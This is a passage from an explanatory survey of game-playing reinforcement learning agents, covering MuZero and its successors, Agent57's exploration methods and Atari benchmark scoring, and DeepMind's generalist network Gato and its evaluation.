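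Search still mattered while MuZero was learning Atari games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, networks that trained with more simulations per move improved faster and finished higher. When the team replaced MuZero's training with the model-free method that R2D2 uses, the agent equalled R2D2's score, well below MuZero's. In Atari, search therefore seems to have been more useful for producing training targets than for choosing moves after training.

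### What does the learned model represent?

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues added a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*. In the board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for several steps and were blurred by about step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ghosts and the ball blurred sooner. In every game, positions from early in training that the final player no longer reached were decoded less accurately.

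These pictures give a rough idea of what MuZero's hidden states contain, but the models were much smaller than DeepMind's and had extra training to make decoding possible.

Guei and colleagues also explain how MuZero can play well with a faulty model. In Go, some value estimates are too high and others too low, so averaging over many simulations cancels much of the error. In *Pong* the errors didn't cancel but stayed within a narrow range. Averaging has limits, though. Scores in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man* fell when the search reached thousands of simulations, while play in Go and Gomoku kept improving.

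In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues directly tested the model's predictions of reward. They trained agents on *Breakout* and two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. For each position, they compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect for MuZero's own way of playing, but errors grew with each further step and were larger for sequences MuZero was unlikely to choose.

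This matters because a search is supposed to find better moves than the player's current policy would choose. To test how well the model supports this, He and colleagues removed the policy's influence on the search and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in *Breakout* and the landing problem. It worked to some extent on the pole, but much worse than the same search with the exact rules. With the policy restored, the search stayed mostly among actions that the model could predict accurately. He and colleagues conclude that the learned model can improve the policy only to a limited extent, and suspect that its main benefit is to give the networks a richer way to represent values and policies.

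That conclusion may not hold for Go, where MuZero's gains from longer search almost matched AlphaZero's. He and colleagues tested simpler problems with far less training, and they left out the value network, which MuZero normally relies on heavily. Still, both studies find that the model is reliable mainly near the positions that MuZero reaches in its own play. A game's rules apply to every position, however unlikely, so MuZero did not learn the rules in that sense.

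### Games of chance

Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledged that MuZero did not address games with hidden information, such as poker, and that its dynamics network was deterministic, so it predicted only one outcome for each action.

A deterministic model can mislead the search in games of chance. Suppose a player draws a card and then decides whether to bet. A good player bets only on high cards, so in the recorded games betting nearly always wins. A model given only the actions learns that "draw, then bet" wins, so the search overrates drawing. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this problem but reports that MuZero did surprisingly well in domains with chance. One reason is that the policy steers the search away from unlikely actions. If most cards are low, the player seldom bets, so the search seldom explores betting.

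Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, used a network to sort the possible effects of an action into discrete outcomes, and then searched over both actions and outcomes. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* introduced Stochastic MuZero, which combines this idea with afterstates. An afterstate is the situation after the player acts but before chance intervenes, such as a backgammon board before the opponent rolls the dice. The search alternates between the player's choices and chance events, sampling the chance events according to learned probabilities.

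Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on both versions, inspected the learned outcomes in a blog post of the same title (2022). In backgammon the model had learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, without being told about dice. In Go it had learned a single outcome, and it played as well as the original MuZero. Stochastic MuZero also beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a strong program, while searching far fewer positions. In the number puzzle 2048 it averaged about 510,000 points, which *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) calls comparable to other learning methods.

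### Large sets of actions

MuZero's search assigns a probability to every possible action, which is impossible when an action is a set of joint angles. A robot with seven joints and only ten positions for each has ten million possible actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from a proposal distribution, usually based on the policy, and searches only among those. Actions that the proposal distribution favors are overrepresented in the sample, so the method corrects the bias by dividing by each action's probability of being drawn. The paper proved that the result approaches that of a full search as the sample grows.

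Sampled MuZero learned to control simulated robots, and it still played Go well when it considered only a small fraction of the possible moves.

### Learning from less data

MuZero performs poorly when it has only a few hours of play to learn from. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) traced this to three problems and fixed them in a version named EfficientZero.

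- Reward, value and policy give the model too little to learn from, especially when points are rare. EfficientZero also trains the dynamics network's predicted hidden state to match the one that the representation network computes from the real next screen.
- The exact moment of a reward can be hard to predict. When the paddle in *Pong* is out of place, it is easy to see that the player will miss the ball but hard to say on which frame. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one.
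- Old games show the rewards of an older, weaker player. EfficientZero uses its latest model to correct value targets based on them.

EfficientZero reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109% of human performance on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play on each. DQN had needed 500 times as much data to reach a mean of 220% and a median of 96%. MuZero's best scores were much higher, but they took 50,000 times as many frames. EfficientZero is therefore the strongest evidence that learning a model does not inherently require as much data as MuZero used.

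A later version, EfficientZero V2, can also handle continuous actions and uses its search to estimate values more reliably. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the best method on Atari 100k.

Researchers continue to extend the MuZero family. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand many parts of the search tree at once, and *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains a single MuZero-style model on many tasks. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on EfficientZero V2 with a model that represents a scene as separate objects.

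These methods don't always transfer to new games with their settings unchanged. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares how quickly people and leading AI reasoning models learn unfamiliar games, includes EfficientZero V2 as a baseline. EfficientZero V2's designers had used one configuration for every task, but the researchers in this study tried 256 configurations in each of 12 cases and let the agent practise on simplified levels first. This may not have been necessary, since the extra tuning was partly meant to give the baseline a fair chance, but it was a return to tuning for each domain.

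## How did Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games?

MuZero set records for average performance on Atari, but it beat the human tester in only 51 of the 57 games. R2D2, the previous record holder, beat the tester in 52. In the games where they fell short, the two agents often learned almost nothing. For example, MuZero averaged 0.4 points in *Venture*, where random play scores 0 and the tester scored 1,187.5.

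Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built Agent57 to fix this. The table lists every game in which MuZero or R2D2 scored below the tester.

| Game | Random | Tester | MuZero | R2D2 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 2,667 | 9,352 |
| *Pitfall!* | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | 18,756 |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 18,765 | 79,716 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 2,048 | 2,624 |
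| *Solaris* | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | 11,248 | 44,200 |
| *Skiing* | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −17,798 | −4,203 |

### Rare rewards and late rewards

In the first four games, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. An agent like DQN starts by acting at random and learns from the rewards it gets, so if random play never scores, it has nothing to learn from. *Pitfall!* is worse, because random exploration loses points. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde point out that agents in such games effectively learn to do nothing, which probably explains the two scores of exactly 0.

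*Skiing* and *Solaris* are hard because rewards come late. In *Skiing*, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier moves added those seconds. Researchers call this problem long-term credit assignment.

Discounting makes Skiing harder to learn. If the skier misses a gate 1,000 steps (about a minute of play) before the end, MuZero's discount of 0.997 shrinks the penalty at the finish to about 5% of its size, as valued at the moment of the mistake (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a discount of 0.9999, the penalty keeps about 90% of its size.

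DeepMind (2020) wrote in its announcement of Agent57 that all earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!*, *Solaris* and *Skiing*. This is a slight exaggeration, because Never Give Up (NGU), the DeepMind agent on which Agent57 builds, had already beaten the human baseline in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*.

### A reward for novelty

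NGU gives itself a bonus for reaching situations it hasn't seen before. The game's own points are the extrinsic reward, *r*ᵉ, and the bonus is the intrinsic reward, *r*ⁱ. The bonus depends on two measures of novelty:

- Novelty within an episode (one game from the start to game over). The agent stores what it has seen so far in the episode and compares each new screen with that memory. To make the comparison, it uses a network that has learned to guess which action the player took between two screens. This encourages it to ignore changes that the player can't affect.
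- Novelty over the whole of training, written α. One network learns to copy the output of another whose weights are random and never change. It gets good at this for familiar kinds of screen, so a large error is a sign that the screen is unfamiliar.

The two combine as follows:

*r*ⁱ = episode novelty × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Novelty over training can multiply the bonus by up to five but can never reduce it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze of rooms, the agent therefore still earns a bonus for crossing the familiar first rooms in each new episode, and up to five times as much in a room it has rarely reached.

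### Thirty-two policies and a way to choose between them

In many games, chasing novelty is a distraction. NGU therefore learns 32 policies at once, and Agent57 does the same. Policy *j* tries to maximise

*r*ᵉ + β*ⱼ* · *r*ⁱ

with its own novelty weight β*ⱼ* and its own discount γ*ⱼ*. Three of Agent57's 32 pairs give an idea of the range:

| Policy | Novelty weight β | Discount γ | Weight on a reward 1,000 steps away |
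|---|---|---|---|
| Most exploitative | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| Eighth in the list | close to 0 | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| Most exploratory | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |

The exploratory policies can focus on near-term rewards because novelty bonuses arrive at almost every step, while the game's own points may be far apart. All 32 policies share the same weights, and the network takes the policy's number as an extra input, so what it learns while exploring can help the policies that play for points.

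NGU spent the same amount of play on each policy, however little some of them helped. Agent57 adds a controller based on a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. The controller works like this:

1. At the start of an episode, it picks one of the 32 policies. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of *average recent score* + 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of recent episodes played with that policy.
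2. The agent plays the whole episode with that policy.
3. The controller records the points earned, without discounting and without the novelty bonus.

The controller considers only the last 160 episodes, because the best policy early in training may be a poor one later. During training, 256 copies of the agent play at once, each with its own controller. A separate evaluator produces the published scores. It considers more episodes and plays the policy with the best recent average.

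The controller's choices differ a lot between games. In *Skiing*, it soon settles on a high discount factor. In *Hero*, it generally chooses policies that weight novelty heavily and have a low discount factor throughout training. In *Gravitar*, *Beam Rider* and several others, it starts with exploratory policies and shifts to ones that give more weight to long-term reward as training goes on.

In *James Bond*, a version of R2D2 without the controller learned to clear the game and scored about 30,000 points. With the controller, which selected very high discounts, it learned to delay the end of the game and scored about 140,000.

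### Separate networks for points and novelty

NGU beat the human tester in only 51 games, the same number as MuZero, so by that count it was no more general. It failed in some games that the other agents played well. At *Surround*, where two snakes try to trap each other, it played about as well as a random player, while R2D2 got the best possible score.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspected that a single network estimates points and novelty poorly when the two are on very different scales. They tested this in a 15×15 room, empty except for one coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the best policy for points goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty visits every other square and avoids it. As they raised the size of the novelty bonus, NGU's policy for points got worse at collecting the coin.

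Agent57 therefore trains two networks of the same design, one for each kind of reward, and adds their outputs:

*Q* = *Q*ᵉ + β*ⱼ* · *Q*ⁱ

The split made training much more stable, even though in theory the sum converges to the same values as a single estimate would. It raised the score in *Surround* from random to nearly optimal, and removing it from Agent57 cut the capped score on ten hard games by more than 20%.

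Agent57 also trains on longer stretches of play. Its network carries a memory from one step to the next, and training can adjust that memory only within a limited window. Doubling the window from 80 to 160 steps (about 11 seconds of play) raised its score in *Solaris* from about 17,000 to 44,000.

### One configuration with a menu inside

Agent57 needs several discounts because no single one seems to work well on every game. When the team trained a version of R2D2 with a fixed discount of 0.9999, its *Skiing* score rose from −14,576 to −4,596. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say this beats the human tester, although the average in their appendix falls just short of the tester's −4,337. They also report that the same discount made training very unstable across the full set of games.

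Their game-by-game scores for this version cover only ten hard games, where the harm was moderate. The score on *Private Eye* fell from about 34,600 to 22,500 and on *Montezuma's Revenge* from 2,300 to about 1,660, while the score on *Solaris* more than doubled. If the harm was as serious as they say, most of it must have been in the other 47 games.

The controller avoids the compromise by choosing a discount for each game. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, which presents the general algorithm Dreamer, says that adjusting an algorithm's settings for sufficiently new tasks takes substantial effort and expertise. Agent57's controller still chooses only from options that people set with Atari in mind, including a top discount they raised to 0.9999 because some Atari games need it.

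### Which average measures generality?

| | Agent57 | R2D2 with controller | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the tester | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 0.03% |

These figures come from the Agent57 paper, which gives MuZero a higher mean and median than MuZero's own paper does, almost certainly because of a typing error. It lists MuZero at 6,785,558.64 in *Asteroids* and 4,549,993.53 in *Beam Rider*, each more than ten times any other listed agent's score. Removing one repeated digit from each number lowers the mean to about 4,998% and the median to 2,041%, in line with MuZero's own paper. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, got the same values from MuZero's published scores. MuZero is ahead of Agent57 on both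 averages with or without this correction.

Neither the mean nor the median is a good measure of generality. MuZero's *Time Pilot* score alone adds about 500 points to its mean, while raising its scores to the tester's level in all six games it failed would add only about 12 and leave the median unchanged.

The capped mean counts each game as at least 0% and at most 100%:

capped score = max(min(human-normalised score, 100%), 0%)

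An agent can get a capped mean of 100% only by matching or beating the tester in every game. DeepMind used the 5th percentile, which shows how an agent does in its worst few games, to argue that Agent57 was more general than its predecessors. The capped mean and the 5th percentile are the right measures of generality, though neither reflects how far an agent surpasses the tester.

R2D2 with the controller, which has Agent57's menu of discounts but not its novelty bonus, beat the human tester in *Skiing* and *Solaris* and fell short only in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*. The discounts therefore seem to deal with most of the problem of late rewards, while the hardest exploration games need the novelty bonus.

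### Skiing and the narrowest wins

Agent57 passed the human baseline in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The hard exploration games took longer, and the last game it passed the baseline in was *Skiing*, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

The human-normalised score in *Skiing* works out as follows:

(−4,202.6 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 12,895.5 / 12,761.2 ≈ 101%

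The best possible score in Skiing is −3,272, or about 108% on the human-normalized scale. No agent could beat the human tester by much, because the tester's score was already close to perfect.

On *Skiing*, Agent57 beat the human baseline by 134 points, but the spread between its training runs was about 608 points, so some runs probably scored below the baseline. The same is probably true of *Private Eye*, where Agent57's human-normalized score was 115% but the spread was almost three times the margin.

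The reporting method also favours the agent. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six runs and reported the highest value this average reached during training. Toromanoff and colleagues criticise reporting the best result and recommend averaging 100 consecutive episodes at points fixed in advance. Under that rule, Agent57 would still have beaten the tester easily in most games, but a win in all 57 is less certain.

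### How strong is the human baseline?

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the 100% mark as the score of a person after two hours of play. Toromanoff and colleagues call it a beginner's score and compare it with the world records registered online for 58 Atari games. On this scale, the median world record is about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%.

Rainbow, one of the best agents of 2018, had a median score of about 200% against the usual human tester but only 4.2% against the human world records. It beat the record in two games.

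The baseline is also hard to beat in a few games and easy to beat in many. The tester was nearly optimal in *Skiing* but scored only 30.5 in *Breakout*, where the best agents reach 864.

The world records are arguably too harsh a standard, because people set them in sessions of several hours, while researchers usually stop an agent after 30 minutes, as the Agent57 team did. In easy games such as *Atlantis*, the agent never dies, so its score depends mostly on how long it may play. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the time limit explained only part of the gap. When they removed it, Rainbow's median score rose from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record and its mean from 17% to 25%.

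They also objected that the Atari emulator always responds in the same way to the same actions, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence. They proposed using sticky actions, a method from Machado and colleagues in which the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Agent57 trained without sticky actions, so some of its scores may be partly due to memorised sequences.

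Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a capped score of 100% does not mark the end of Atari research and that all current algorithms are far from optimal in some games. Their result shows that one method can reach a competent beginner's level in every game in a varied set, which no earlier method had done, but not that Agent57 plays Atari as well as the best people do.

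### Atari since Agent57

The most direct successor to Agent57 is MEME, which Kapturowski and colleagues introduced in 2022. It beat the human baseline in all 57 games within 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than Agent57 needed. The median reduction per game was 35 times, and the largest was 721 times, in *Skiing*. The last games MEME mastered were hard exploration games.

MEME keeps Agent57's 32 policies, novelty bonus and controller, and changes how the network learns from play:

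- Agent57, like DQN, computes its training targets with an older copy of its weights, so news of a rare reward spreads slowly. MEME uses the latest weights. To keep training stable, it skips an update when the new estimate has moved too far from the old copy's and the update would push it further away.
- Agent57 trains only the policy that played an episode. MEME trains all 32 on every episode.
- Estimates for different policies can differ enormously in size, so MEME rescales the errors to stop the largest from dominating.
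- The network is deeper, and a second output learns a smoothed version of the policy, which would otherwise change abruptly from one update to the next.

When the team removed these changes one at a time, performance suffered most when they went back to the older copy of the weights without the limit on updates. MEME also replaced Agent57's fully separate networks for points and novelty with a single, mostly shared network, which saves computation and lets both parts learn from the same basic features.

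MEME also performed similarly with sticky actions, which answers one objection to Agent57. But Kapturowski and colleagues tuned its settings on eight of the 57 games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!*, *Skiing* and *Solaris*. These are some of the games that determine whether an agent beats the human baseline on all 57, so MEME's success on them is weaker evidence of generality than success on games not used for tuning.

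Since then, researchers have improved typical scores and reduced the computing power needed. *Beyond the Rainbow* (Clark, 2025) reports an interquartile mean of 760% of the tester's level on 60 games after 200 million frames each. A high-end desktop PC can complete such a run within 12 hours.

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe Disco57, a learning rule that a computer found by trial and error rather than one that people wrote. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, reports an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than that of earlier rules people designed. The search for Disco57 used Atari games, so its success on other benchmarks, such as the dungeon game *NetHack*, is better evidence of generality.

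An interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results. It is a sensible way to compare typical performance, but it would ignore complete failure in about 14 of the 57 games. These scores are therefore not comparable with Agent57's capped mean, and they don't show whether the newer methods can handle the games MuZero failed at.

Lintunen and Machado (2026) return to those games in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns skills that last for many steps, called options. A network identifies features of the game that change slowly and that the player can influence, such as which part of a maze the character is in. For each feature, Wayfarer learns one skill that increases it and another that decreases it. Its main policy can choose a whole skill as if it were a single action, which makes Wayfarer much more likely to reach distant places than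 random joystick movements would.

Wayfarer seems to use these skills mainly at the edge of what it has explored, and to return to ordinary actions in familiar regions. With one configuration, it has the best results so far on the ten hard games from the Agent57 paper among agents that learn from a single stream of play. Agent57 had 256 streams, so the result is about learning from less experience, not necessarily about reaching the highest scores. The largest gains were in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*.

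In 2025, agents still trailed the best human players. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that LBC, the strongest agent in its comparison, averages 11,236% on the usual scale. On a capped measure where the world record is 100%, LBC averages 76.67%, and no agent has passed 80%.

All these agents also train a new network for each game. One network that plays all 57 does much worse. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that JAT, a generalist network, reached 772% in *Boxing* and 270% in *Assault* but only 17% in *Alien*, 6% in *Amidar* and 1% in *Asteroids*. Adjusting JAT's behaviour during play raised its score in *Alien* to 26% but lowered its score in *Battle Zone* from 47% to 36%.

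## Can one network with one set of weights do many tasks, as Gato did?

Gato extended the idea of a shared network well beyond Atari. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and many of its 604 tasks were not games.

Gato learned to predict the next action in recordings of other players, whereas AlphaZero, MuZero and Agent57 learned from their own play. Most of the recorded players were specialist reinforcement learning agents with results at or near the best known for their tasks. Reed and colleagues recorded these specialists while they were still learning, so the recordings included bad play. Gato did better when trained only on episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score.

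In most cases, somebody had to build a system that could do a task before Gato could learn it. Reed and colleagues trained Gato by imitation for simplicity, and saw no reason in principle why a network like it couldn't also learn from reward.

### One stream of tokens

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, and gives a probability for each possible next token. In a language model, the tokens are fragments of words. Gato's designers had to convert all its other kinds of data into tokens too.

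| Kind of data | How Gato encodes it | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Fragments of words | 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses and other whole numbers | Used as they are | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles, torques and other continuous readings | Squeezed into the range −1 to 1, then cut into 1,024 equal steps | 32,000 to 33,023 |
| Images | Cut into patches of 16×16 pixels, which a small network turns into lists of numbers | None, because Gato only reads images |

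A joint torque of 0.5, for example, falls into step 768 and becomes token 32,768. Button presses use the same numbers as text tokens, so the network must use context to distinguish whether a 7 is part of a word or a joystick position.

For example, Gato controlled a real robot arm that stacks coloured blocks and acts 20 times a second. At each step Gato receives two camera images of 128×128 pixels, each split into 64 patches, followed by readings from the joints and gripper. After a separator comes the action, which is five numbers: three for the direction of movement, one more for velocity and one for the gripper. The recorded robot data works out at about 156 tokens per step, or about 62,000 for a 20-second attempt.

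Training uses the same kind of loss as a language model:

*L* = −Σ *m* · log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

The mask *m* is 1 for text and recorded actions, and 0 for images and sensor readings. Gato therefore learns to write and act but is not trained to predict what it will see next. If a specialist moved the joystick left and Gato had given that move a probability of 0.25, the move adds 1.39 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Reward is not in the formula and only affected which recordings the team kept.

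### How does Gato know which task it faces?

Several tasks can share the same images and controls. For example, the block-stacking robot's task could be to put red on blue or blue on green, and the first camera image doesn't show which. Many earlier multi-task agents received a label identifying the task. Gato instead receives a prompt, usually part of a successful demonstration.

To teach the network to use prompts, Reed and colleagues started a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt from another episode by the same specialist on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, so in many tasks they showed the goal.

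To play, Gato then repeats a short loop:

1. It reads the first 1,024 tokens of the demonstration.
2. It reads the current observation.
3. It produces the action one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it.
4. The program turns the tokens back into a button press or motor command, carries it out, and returns a new observation.

By making the task clear from the start, the demonstration in the prompt also reduces the risk of a failure of imitation that Reed and colleagues call self-delusion. Gato's input includes its own past actions, so a chance move that fits the wrong task becomes evidence that it is doing that task, and its later moves may fit that task too.

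Prompts were seriously limited, though, because the network can attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time. For the robot arm, that covers six or seven steps, or about a third of a second of a 20-second demonstration. This is enough to identify a task the network already knows but hardly enough to teach it a new one, and in early tests on new environments Gato did no better with a demonstration than without.

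### Why was it so small?

Gato has about 1.2 billion weights, while PaLM, a language model that Google published the same spring, has 540 billion. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control the real robot in real time.

At 20 actions a second, each action has to be ready within 50 milliseconds. Gato produces the five numbers of an action one after another, and each requires a pass through the network. That leaves at most about 10 milliseconds per number, minus the time it takes to read the new images. A larger network would have been slower and delayed the arm. Reed and colleagues expected faster hardware to allow larger networks over time.

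The limit affected all of Gato's tasks, including those that didn't need speed, because the same weights also controlled a robot. A chat program, for example, can take a second to answer.

### What was in the 604 tasks?

The training data contained 63 million episodes of control tasks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens, along with web text, captioned images and questions about pictures. Control tasks made up 85% of what the network was trained on. Training took about four days on 256 of Google's specialised chips.

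Gato's 604 tasks seem to be 596 control tasks and eight sets of text and images. They are less varied than one would expect from that number. DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D worlds that test navigation and vision, supplies 254 of them, and another 110 are versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies balance, swing or walk. Atari supplies 79, in two sets of games.

Gato also practiced unevenly across datasets. It processed about 524 billion tokens in training (a million updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens). Given each dataset's share of the training mix, it must have gone through the main Atari recordings about 40 times but seen only about 2% of the largest Control Suite set. Reed and colleagues chose these shares so that the domains with the most data would not crowd out the rest.

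### How well did it do?

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on the simulated tasks using a scale where 0% is the level of random play and 100% is the level of the specialist whose recordings it learned from. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

| Domain | Tasks in training | Gato's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 51 in the main set | Average human score or better in 23 games, and more than double it in 11 |
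| BabyAI (following written instructions in a grid of rooms) | 46 | Above 80% of the specialist on all but three levels |
| Meta-World (a simulated robot arm) | 45 | Above 50% on 44 tasks, above 80% on 35, above 90% on 3 |
| DeepMind Control Suite, standard version | 30 | Above 50% on 21 tasks and above 80% on 18 |

An agent that earns half of a specialist's score is competent at best. On Meta-World, Gato was usually good and rarely excellent. On the hardest BabyAI level it scored 75%, compared with 77% and 90% for two earlier systems, though both had trained on that single task with a million demonstrations.

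Gato's Atari result is weaker than it looks when compared with Agent57's. The 23 games include *Pong*, *Bowling* and *Time Pilot*, where quick reactions are enough, but none of the six games at which MuZero or R2D2 had failed, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Skiing*.

To measure how much sharing one network lowered Gato's scores, Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone. It beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, and in the other seven, the specialist agents that had produced its training data were also below the human average. Gato's lower count of 23 games therefore reflects the hundreds of other tasks it had to learn. Reed and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, which is likely, although the Atari-only network presumably also saw much more Atari during training.

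On the real robot, Gato stacked blocks of shapes that were absent from its training. It succeeded in 24.5% of attempts with the first set of shapes and 66.5% with the fifth, while an earlier network trained only to stack blocks managed 23% and 66%. Sharing one set of weights across many tasks does not seem to have made Gato worse at stacking. It was weaker at conversation, where its replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

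### The four tasks it had never seen

In the paper's most informative experiment, the team kept four tasks out of training and then trained the network further on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They used a version with 364 million weights to save computing power, and compared four kinds of initial training: on all the data, on data from the same domain only, on text and images only, and none.

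| Held-out task | Which preparation worked best | Did text and images alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a cart | All the data, then the same domain | No |
| Assemble parts with a simulated arm | All the data, by a small margin over the same domain | No, they made it worse |
| Collect apples in a 3D world | The same domain, with nothing gained from adding others | Yes |
| *Boxing*, an Atari game | No preparation | No |

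The gap between "all the data" and "same domain only" measures the effect of the other domains. That effect was clear for the pole task, small for the arm task and absent for the apple task, where training in other 3D worlds already brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19. Most of the benefit came from closely related tasks.

Training on text and images helped with the 3D worlds, which look somewhat like photographs, so what a network learns from captioning pictures is useful there too. It didn't help with the pole and arm tasks, whose inputs are numbers rather than pictures.

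*Boxing* is the most awkward case, because Gato had trained on dozens of other Atari games and that didn't seem to help. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from everything else. They cite a 2016 study by Rusu and colleagues that found Atari games differ so much in appearance, controls and strategy that skill in one seldom carries over to another.

Gato did much better on the robot. All of its stacking data showed a robot putting the red block on the blue one. For a new task, blue on green, people steered the arm through 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes. After further training on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the blue-on-green demonstrations would move towards the blue block and sometimes pick it up, but it completed a stable stack only once in 200 attempts.

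In a related test with new block shapes, Gato needed ten demonstrations to match the specialist that had produced them, and it slightly exceeded the specialist after 100 or 1,000. Gato's training data in this test also included how successful each recorded attempt had been, so it could learn to aim for the better ones.

### "The Game is Over"

The paper ends with the claim that by scaling up the same basic approach "we can build a useful general-purpose agent". Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the project, went further on Twitter in May 2022. "The Game is Over!" he wrote, meaning that the remaining work towards human-level AI was a matter of scale. Besides larger models, his list of what to scale included better memory, faster networks, and more kinds of data. Critics replied that Gato was a collection of narrow skills stored in one file, and that adding more skills would not produce general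 intelligence.

If Gato only stored separate skills, training on some tasks should not help it learn new ones. If it learned something general, that training should help with many new tasks, and larger networks should benefit more.

The robot results count against the critics. A gap between 60% and 0.5% is very hard to explain unless the network reused what it had learned about gripping and lifting. The pole and apple results also fit poorly with the idea that Gato is a collection of unrelated skills. But on *Boxing* the critics' description seems right, and Gato could do none of the held-out tasks without further training. The network that has learned a new task is a copy with different weights, and it may have become worse at the old tasks.

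Reed and colleagues compared networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger ones did consistently better on the training tasks after the same amount of data. Larger networks also adapted to new block shapes in simulation from fewer demonstrations. But only one size of network was tested on the four held-out tasks, so it was unclear whether a Gato ten times larger would have overcome its difficulty with *Boxing*. De Freitas's 2022 claim about scale was a forecast, which the paper supported only for tasks that resemble the training data.

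### One network for all of Atari

Other researchers had tried training one network on many Atari games. One obstacle is that some games have much larger scores than others. When one network learns them all by trial and error, the errors from the high-scoring games dominate every update, and the network learns the rest poorly.

PopArt, a method that van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, deals with this by rescaling the targets to a similar range during training. It also adjusts the network's last layer so that the rescaling doesn't disturb what the network has already learned to predict. In 2019 Hessel and colleagues extended PopArt to many games at once, and one network playing all 57 games reached a median score above the human tester's. This was a big step for a shared network, though single-game agents soon reached medians of about 2,000% of the human score.

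The Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022) learned from recordings, as Gato did, but treated bad play differently. Its training sequences included images, actions and the score that followed each moment. When playing, it picked actions associated with a high score, so it could learn from weak episodes without copying them.

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) compares the Atari results of this network, Gato and the paper's own generalist, GEA, as percentages of expert performance.

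| Network | What it trained on | How it learned Atari | Atari result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Atari | Recordings of mixed quality, with scores | 85% |
| GEA | Robots, games, navigation, phone screens | Imitating successful episodes | 32.7% |
| Gato | 604 mixed tasks | Imitating good episodes | 31% |

The comparison is rough, since Gato was trained on its own unreleased recordings and the three systems may not have been measured against the same experts. Still, the gap is large and agrees with the result from the version of Gato trained only on Atari. A network trained only on Atari games gets fairly close to specialists, while one that must also control robots and process text is only competent at the games.

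### Starting from a language model

DeepMind next used Gato's architecture for robot arms only, in *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023). RoboCat receives an image of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl, instead of a demonstration. Even failed attempts are therefore useful for training, because every recording shows how to reach the state it ended in.

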